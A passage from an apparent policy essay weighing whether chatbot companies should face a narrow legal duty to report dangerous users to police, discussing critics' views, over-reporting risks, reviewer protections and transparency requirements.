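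Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, does not think Anthropic should have stayed quiet, but he objects that its policies describe what the company may do without specifying who decides, how quickly, or against what threshold. Since August 2025, OpenAI has at least had a published threshold that the public can debate.

### A legal standard or company discretion

Tim Marple, the former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants mandatory reporting laws. He told NPR, in an article that OPB republished, that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. A company's concern for its image can make it more or less likely to call the police, and outsiders can't see how that concern affected a given decision. Marple's criticism does not depend on whether the plaintiffs are right about who overruled whom in June.

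If a law required reports, the company's employees would still read the chats and judge the risk, but those who wanted to call the police would have a stronger argument. In June 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, staff who wanted to do so could appeal only to an internal rule, which their leaders could interpret. If a statute had required a report, they could have told those leaders that refusing would break the law. The statute would also have applied to every chatbot company, so a user banned by one could not have switched to another that didn't report.

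Diab raises the strongest objection to a legal duty to report, which is that a company would protect itself by reporting anything ambiguous. The objection applies fully to a duty as broad as the one in the Manchin and Cornyn bill. It is weaker against a duty that arises only when trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a serious danger to other people, because most violent chats would never meet that standard.

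A narrow duty has its own weakness, because a company could discourage reviewers from writing such conclusions down. Legislators could respond by requiring companies to record a reason for their decision in every case that reaches senior staff, and by letting a regulator read a sample of the decisions not to report. They would also need to protect reviewers who make a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Otherwise reviewers would take a personal risk each time they decided not to report, and the company would again report everyone.

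On balance, a narrow legal duty to report looks better than leaving the matter to each company, if it uses the test of urgency from *Smith v. Jones* and does not require companies to search for dangerous users. The case for it rests more on accountability than on proof that it would prevent attacks, and Edwards's result is a reason not to assume that it would. Before making failure to report an offence, a legislature could gather better evidence by requiring companies to publish how many users they report and what the police find.
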